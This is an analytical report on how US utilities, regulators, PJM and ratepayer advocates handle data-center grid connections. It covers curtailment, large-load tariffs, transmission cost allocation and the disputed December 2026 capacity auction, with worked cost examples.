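Utilities answer that their caution is about reliability. They have to maintain service even if a data center ignores a request to use less power, and customers blame them for outages. Silicon Valley Power is good evidence that this concern is genuine, because it makes one of the strictest demands for control even though it is city-owned and has no shareholders who profit from construction.

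The financial incentive is also real, but it doesn't always favor delay. A data center that connects three years early starts paying that much sooner, and a utility with more projects than it can finance may be glad to postpone one. AES Ohio would still have plenty to build if flexibility halved its expected growth. The conflict is probably sharpest at a slow-growing utility, where a single large line would make up much of the new investment.

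State commissions can reduce the conflict by letting shareholders keep a small part of the savings from avoided upgrades, as the Brattle model assumes. Customers then receive a little less of the savings. The commission also has to judge which upgrades the utility would otherwise have built, because a utility that earns money from avoided projects has a reason to propose expensive ones.

### Do flexible data centers need special treatment?

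*Data centers don't need special treatment to get power faster* (Madaeni, 2026), a November opinion article in Utility Dive, proposes a clearer path to power for any project that makes its demand more predictable, controllable and financially secure. Madaeni heads Verse, which sells software that controls when data centers' batteries charge and discharge, so the company would benefit from such a rule.

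This is more a fairer version of AEMA's bargain than an objection to it. A steel mill that can shut down its furnaces for 50 hours a year would qualify on the same terms as a data center. The test also includes financial security, whereas AEMA's principles focus on how a data center operates.

FERC's June orders broadly fit this approach because they apply to manufacturers as well as data centers, but their 50-megawatt threshold leaves out many flexible factories. Grid operators have some reason for a threshold, since studying every small customer this way would take more engineering time than it saved. Still, the owner of a 30-megawatt factory could reasonably complain that a much larger and richer neighbor had a faster option.

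One can also argue that flexible customers should get no reward beyond the connection the grid can physically support. A data center that stays off a power line during its few overloaded hours doesn't delay anyone. It needs a service that accounts for this limit, which FERC is asking for, but it doesn't need priority in the queue. Flexible projects can still cause delays at the study stage, because a utility has a limited number of engineers. If they study flexible projects first, other applicants wait longer even when the grid has room for them.

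### The off-grid alternative

One argument for faster connections is that developers who can't get them may build their own power plants and stay off the grid. The delay gives them a motive, since Brancucci and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at three to seven years, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the data center itself.

Off-grid data centers that burn gas are usually worse for air quality than grid-connected ones. The 100-megawatt data center in the running example uses about 700,000 megawatt-hours a year. If it were connected to the grid and used its own generators to cover 25 megawatts for 70 hours, they would produce 1,750 megawatt-hours. An off-grid site would generate about 400 times as much beside its neighbors. The grid's power plants pollute too, but they are often more efficient than small turbines and farther from homes. The lawsuit over xAI's turbines near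 Memphis shows how serious the local effects can be.

The comparison is different for electricity bills. An off-grid data center buys no capacity in PJM's auction and needs no transmission upgrade, so it avoids the two costs that residents have most reason to fear. It pays nothing toward existing lines, but neither does a perfectly flexible data center if the utility allocates transmission costs according to peak demand. Other customers could still pay more indirectly, because off-grid plants compete with utilities for gas and scarce turbines. In a region with spare capacity, those customers would also miss out on the revenue that a grid-connected data center might bring.

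Going off-grid is also hard. The operator needs a gas supply, air permits and enough spare generators to cover breakdowns, and the turbine shortage that delays utilities can also delay a private plant. Some operators may later ask for a grid connection as backup. The utility would then have to be ready to supply the whole data center the moment its private plant failed, possibly during a cold spell when the grid was already short of power.

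As a middle course, a data center can share a site with a power plant but keep a limited grid connection. FERC ordered PJM in December 2025 to offer four kinds of transmission service for such sites, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In June 2026, FERC set terms for the three that were new, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026). When a developer threatens to leave the grid, a regulator can therefore ask why a limited connection wouldn't be enough.

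## How ratepayer advocates answered

No ratepayer advocate seems to have replied to AEMA by name in the eleven weeks after its launch. News coverage appears to include no reply from a state consumer office or from the Citizens Utility Board (CUB), which represents household customers in Illinois. But NASUCA, the state offices' national association, or the campaign groups Public Citizen and AARP may have commented somewhere less prominent.

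Ratepayer advocates have often commented on data centers in general, mostly before the alliance's launch. Their position is closer to the alliance's bargain than one might expect. Several want PJM to curtail data centers during shortages, but as a condition for connecting without new supply, and they also want data centers to pay their costs.

### What counts as a fair share

David Lapp heads the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents residential customers and led many of the advocates' joint filings on data centers in 2026. Speaking to PJM's board for his counterparts across the region, he urged it to make data centers pay all their own costs, according to the office's *People's Counsel addresses PJM Board*. He objected to using high prices to attract new power plants, because existing customers pay those prices too. He also pointed out that PJM forecasts flat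 or falling demand over the next ten years from everyone except data centers.

Utilities and technology companies more often promise that data centers will pay their "fair share", which can mean several things. Take the earlier example of a 100-megawatt data center that needs an upgrade costing $20 million a year, on a network whose existing customers pay $200 million:

| What the data center pays for | Data center pays | Other customers pay |
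|---|---|---|
| A share of all lines, by peak demand | $11 million | $209 million |
| The upgrade it caused | $20 million | $200 million |
| The upgrade and a share of the older lines | $30 million | $190 million |

A company could call any of these its fair share. Lapp's standard requires at least $20 million. The operator could reasonably object to $30 million, which would pay for all of the new equipment and for lines that other customers were already using.

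Flexibility can have the same result for other customers as full payment. If the data center never draws power from the grid at peak demand, the utility needs no upgrade and other customers still pay $200 million. An inflexible data center that pays the full $20 million also meets Lapp's standard on transmission, but it would fail the alliance's test of a good grid citizen. It would still draw 100 megawatts on the coldest morning of the year, so it would need to bring new capacity to avoid worsening a shortage.

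### How a large-load tariff works

States mostly use large-load tariffs to try to make data centers pay their costs. David Pomerantz, of the utility watchdog group the Energy and Policy Institute, calls these tariffs an improvement on the private deals that many utilities used to negotiate. But he also warns in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (2026) that a tariff doesn't guarantee that data centers cover their costs.

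A typical tariff has four main protections. Suppose a utility builds equipment for the data center that costs $10 million a year for 30 years, and charges $100,000 a year per megawatt. If the data center uses all 100 megawatts for 30 years, it covers the cost. The protections matter if it doesn't:

| Protection | Example | What other customers may still have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payment | 80% of the contracted amount, or $8 million a year | $2 million a year if the data center uses only 60 megawatts |
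| Contract length | 15 years | $10 million a year for 15 more years if the data center then leaves |
| Exit fee | All remaining minimum payments, or $80 million if it leaves after 5 years | $2 million a year until year 15, then $10 million a year |
| Collateral | $40 million in cash or bank guarantees | The other $40 million of the exit fee if the company goes bankrupt |

Without the minimum payment, a data center using 60 megawatts would pay only $6 million a year, so the minimum halves the shortfall. A longer contract and more collateral would protect other customers better but also make a project harder to finance, which is a bigger obstacle for a small developer than for Google.

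If the utility bases the minimum payment on contracted megawatts, even a data center that stays off the grid at peak demand pays toward the existing lines.

Mike Jacobs, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, calls the existing protections "half-measures". The main example in Jacobs (2026), *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not*, is ComEd, the Chicago area's utility, which proposed requiring a security deposit from new data centers. The deposit would protect against unpaid bills, but it wouldn't change how the utility divides costs among its customers. In the example of the $20 million upgrade, other customers would still pay $9 million more than before even if the data center paid every bill on time.

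Jacobs is right that such deposits address only the risk of default, but he goes too far in writing that they save ratepayers no money. As he acknowledges, they help recover costs that other customers would otherwise bear if a data center business failed. In the table, the collateral is worth $40 million to those customers.

Secrecy can also make a tariff hard to judge. Alabama Power says its contracts with data centers will protect other customers, but it redacted every key term and number in the contracts it filed, Pomerantz writes. Its proposed rate schedule gives no figures for contract length or minimum bills. Regulators would have 45 days to examine each contract, which would then take effect unless they disapproved it. The terms may be good, but advocates can't check them without seeing them, and the short deadline makes it easier for a bad contract to pass.

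### Costs a state cannot reassign

The advocates objected to FERC's June order to PJM because even a well-designed state tariff can't reach every cost. FERC had left states to protect their retail customers and asked PJM for more transparency about transmission costs. On 17 July, the advocates told FERC that this was not enough. Howland counted advocates from five states, but the Maryland office's release lists offices in four: Maryland, Ohio, Delaware and Illinois.

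PJM's federally approved rules determine how much each utility or other transmission customer pays. A state commission can divide its utility's bill among that utility's retail customers, but it can't shift part of the bill to a utility in another state. So more transparency would show Maryland's regulators how much their residents were paying for data centers elsewhere, but it wouldn't let them change that amount.

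The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* gives a simple example in which a data center adds 200 megawatts to peak demand and requires $232 million of transmission investment, which costs $36 million in the first year. Under PJM's rules, other customers pay $15 million of that, or 42%. This is close to their 45% share in the earlier example, where they pay $9 million of a $20 million upgrade. The office says its figure is probably too low, because it leaves out projects whose costs PJM spreads across its whole region.

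FERC's approach could still work where the data center and the customers paying the $15 million share a utility. The state could then use a large-load tariff to recover that amount from the data center. The advocates see legal and practical obstacles even to this, and say FERC assumes states have powers they don't clearly have.

They also wanted FERC to clarify how much data centers would pay under its proposed agreements for recovering transmission costs, and to make sure the money promptly reached the customers who had covered those costs. If a utility keeps the money until its next rate case, it doesn't lower anyone's bill in the meantime.

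In a separate complaint in May, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel said that PJM's rules would add $1.6 billion to Maryland customers' bills over ten years. Lapp argued that these customers did not cause the need for the new lines and would not benefit much from them. It is often, but not always, hard to tell which customer caused the need for a line. *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports plans for billions of dollars of transmission equipment whose only purpose is to connect data centers. Charging data centers for all of that equipment would be fairly straightforward.

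Permanent flexibility would help here too. If the data center in the Maryland office's example accepted a limit that made the $232 million investment unnecessary, other customers would not have to pay the $15 million.

### Curtailment as a condition

The advocates and the market monitor have proposed several ways to stop data centers from raising capacity prices. The strictest is to make data centers wait to connect. In November 2025, the monitor complained to FERC that PJM was letting large data centers connect when it couldn't serve them reliably. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel supported the complaint, along with offices from Pennsylvania, Illinois, Ohio and Delaware. FERC denied it, but according to a commentary on Energy Central, the policy question remained open, and FERC expected PJM to start a formal process if it wanted more authority over large customers' connections.

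The monitor would prefer data centers to bring their own new generation. In the earlier example, a new data center raised the capacity price from $100 to $101. The price could stay at $100 if the data center added enough capacity to cover its demand and a share of the reserves, or if PJM could count on cutting the data center's power during a shortage.

PJM's curtailment plan, filed in August, would have given data centers a choice between these two options. It applied to new customers of at least 50 megawatts. From June 2027, those that brought no capacity would have lost power before PJM took its other pre-emergency measures, and PJM would not have bought capacity for them.

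CUB was "relieved" by the change. PJM's board had at first wanted to keep these data centers in the auction, which would have made everyone pay for capacity the data centers weren't going to use. According to *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable* (Chilsen, 2026), CUB had repeatedly fought to get PJM even to consider removing them. The PJM Legislators' Collaborative (2026), which represents legislators from 11 states and Washington, D.C., had asked on 31 July for the same change to take effect immediately.

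The advocates come closest to AEMA on this point. Both would let a data center connect before there is enough generation to serve it at every hour, as long as it gives up power when the grid is short. But AEMA presents giving up power as a service that deserves a reward, while CUB sees it as the least a data center should do if it brings no supply. PJM's plan also let data centers receive compensation for mandatory cuts and left states to decide which customers would pay. Chilsen notes that PJM said data centers could waive the money, and that under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which developers signed at the White House, they should.

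The advocates were much less happy with PJM's plan for a one-time "backstop" purchase of about 7,000 megawatts. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel objects in *OPC asks federal regulators to reject PJM 'backstop' procurement of generation* that PJM would commit to 15 years of payments based on very uncertain forecasts. PJM would also charge the costs to areas where customers other than data centers might have to pay them. The office estimated that the purchase could cost existing customers of two Maryland utilities, Baltimore Gas and Electric and Potomac Edison, up to $562 million.

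It suggested a "subscription-based" purchase instead. The utilities and suppliers that serve data centers would decide how much capacity to buy and would carry the financial risk. This would discourage inflated forecasts, because a supplier that asked for too much would have to pay for the excess.

Utilities' lower forecasts have since supported the advocates' doubts. In November, Howland reported that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts. If so, the original plan could have tied customers to 15-year contracts for more than 6,000 megawatts they didn't need.

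The advocates suffered a bigger loss on 9 October, when FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan. Clara Summers of Consumers for a Better Grid wrote in *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026) that the decision left consumers exposed to another year of "punishing electricity prices". The decision also left PJM without its planned way of removing data centers from the December auction.

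### The dispute over the December auction

PJM scheduled its auction for the 2029/30 supply year for 9 December 2026. The first warning about the auction's forecast came before AEMA existed. In *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel dated 28 August, Lapp told PJM that it was about to use an outdated forecast. PJM was introducing stricter checks on utilities' claims about large customers, but it usually finishes a new forecast in February, two months after the auction.

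Lapp's best evidence came from Exelon, which owns ComEd and several other utilities in PJM's territory. In July, Exelon cut its total of "high probability" projects to 11 gigawatts, from 18 seven months earlier. The 7-gigawatt reduction is big for one company and slightly larger than PJM's shortfall in its previous auction. The reduction and the shortfall aren't directly comparable, though, because many of those projects might have opened after 2030 or used less than their full capacity at first.

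The letter asked only that PJM be ready to adjust the auction's inputs as better information arrived. In reply, Mills (2026), PJM's chief executive, referred to the curtailment plan, which was then before FERC. After FERC rejected most of that plan, the advocates wrote to PJM's leaders on 18 November asking them to delay the auction. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. The market monitor also called for a delay, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

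PJM's board refused. On 27 November, advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC to postpone the auction and order a separate one for data centers, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). Maryland Governor Wes Moore supported them. The request was still pending on 2 December, a week before the auction date.

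Separate auctions could save existing customers a lot of money. Suppose these customers need 100,000 megawatts, which plant owners would supply at $100 per megawatt-day, but adding 5,000 megawatts for data centers raises the price to $300. Existing customers would pay $10.95 billion a year in a combined auction, but $3.65 billion if data centers had their own. Data centers would pay about $550 million either way. The real saving would be smaller, partly because PJM has a price floor of roughly $175.

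Plant owners would receive $7.3 billion less in this example. Constellation and NRG, both AEMA members, own plants in PJM's territory, so they would probably lose money under the advocates' remedy. FERC would also need a rule to stop owners from withholding plants from the first auction to get the higher price in the second.

PJM's lawyers told FERC that this "sweeping change" couldn't reasonably be settled in an emergency case begun less than two weeks before the auction. They also said that uncertainty about data centers was no different from the other uncertainties in PJM's forecasts. The complaint about timing is fair when applied to a separate auction, but PJM had known about the forecast problem since August. The second argument is weaker because when a single utility owner can remove 7 gigawatts of likely projects at once, the uncertainty is much larger than for, say, household air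 conditioning.

Paula Conboy, who chairs PJM's board, made a stronger argument. If PJM removes data centers from the auction, it may buy less capacity, which could weaken reliability. This is true if the data centers open and PJM can't curtail them. FERC had just blocked most of the plan that would have let PJM curtail them. But if the projects never open, removing them does no harm. The merits of a delay therefore depend largely on how much of the forecast demand is real, which the new forecast due in February should help show.

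Conboy also said the price cap protects customers. It does prevent an even larger increase, but the last three auctions all cleared at the cap, so it hasn't brought the price back down. The advocates said PJM would still have two and a half years to hold the auction before the supply year begins, and that it had held earlier auctions closer to the years they covered. They also warned FERC that it might be unable to order refunds or a rerun afterwards. A delay would, however, make plant owners and developers wait longer for prices they use to plan investments.

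The advocates also object to who writes PJM's rules. In July, FERC told PJM to reform its governance by the end of September. Summers writes that PJM's members then voted, over the opposition of most consumer advocates, for a proposal that would let members veto the states. She wants FERC to reject the proposal and give states a formal role. If power companies keep most of the influence, AEMA may find PJM easier to persuade than the advocates do.

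### Support with conditions

On 8 September, eight days before the launch, Pomerantz proposed a bargain much like the alliance's. Governments would offer data centers faster connections, but only if how they operate and what they pay leave other customers better off. AEMA's principles are mostly about how data centers operate, while Pomerantz gives payment equal weight. He also thinks data centers on the grid can lower other people's rates if regulators get the rules right, so he accepts the economic argument behind Sivaram's case.

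Pomerantz worries most about data centers leaving the grid. He cites reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data center in West Texas that would run on its own gas plant, and that Microsoft and Chevron are planning one of about 2 gigawatts some 30 miles away. BNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that the off-grid gas projects it tracks would raise US power-sector emissions by 20% to 33% if developers built them all. Pomerantz concedes that many of them are speculative. But the threat gives even regulators with little sympathy for data center companies a reason to offer them faster connections.

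It would be a mistake to let that threat weaken the terms. A developer that can credibly leave the grid has more bargaining power, and could use it to ask for a discount as well as speed. Pomerantz avoids this by treating speed as the reward, which is sensible. He thinks data center companies care about speed above all else, so they should be willing to pay full price for it.

He expects investor-owned utilities to resist at least as much as data center developers do, because the reforms would threaten their profits.

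The Union of Concerned Scientists wants state regulators to give priority to data centers with the best clean energy plans, Jacobs writes. A data center that used diesel generators to leave the grid at peak demand might get a fast connection under AEMA's technology-neutral approach, but it would rank low under the Union's. A state that wanted both flexibility and clean energy would have to decide which mattered more when a project offered only one.

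### What the pledges require

The industry's broadest answer on costs is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which developers of large data centers signed at the White House on 4 March 2026 and utilities also backed. In passages the Maryland office quotes, the developers promise to pay for new power delivery infrastructure and to pay "the full cost of" the resources needed to meet their new demand. The pledge goes well beyond AEMA's principles, which cover interconnection costs but not new power plants.

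Ratepayers don't seem to have a direct way to collect on the pledge. The Maryland office cites it to FERC as evidence that developers have already agreed to the principle, while asking for changes to PJM's rules or the rejection of PJM's plans. Summers likewise says FERC's October decision contradicted the pledge, but she argues that FERC must act because of its legal duty to protect the public. Jacobs dismisses the industry's assurances as "words, not promises".

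A promise to pay is much easier to enforce once it is in a signed contract or an approved tariff, because the utility can then collect a minimum payment through the courts or draw on the company's collateral. The special tariffs that Google negotiated in Minnesota and Nevada therefore protect ratepayers better than its statement that it pays its own way. Anthropic could fairly easily put its promise to pay for grid upgrades into a contract, but its promise about electricity prices would be harder to write into one.

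Some companies have resisted binding commitments to pay the costs they cause. In Illinois, Microsoft argued that regulators shouldn't require it to sign them, according to Jacobs. A company might object to the terms and still intend to pay, but regulators can't set rates based on its intentions.

PJM's rules also make it harder for a willing company to keep its word. In the Maryland office's example, the rules assign $15 million of the first year's cost to other customers, some of whom may be served by different utilities. The data center's operator could offer to repay them, but its utility might have no approved way to pass the money to a household in another state. FERC would have to change the rules to make the data center pay the full $36 million from the start.
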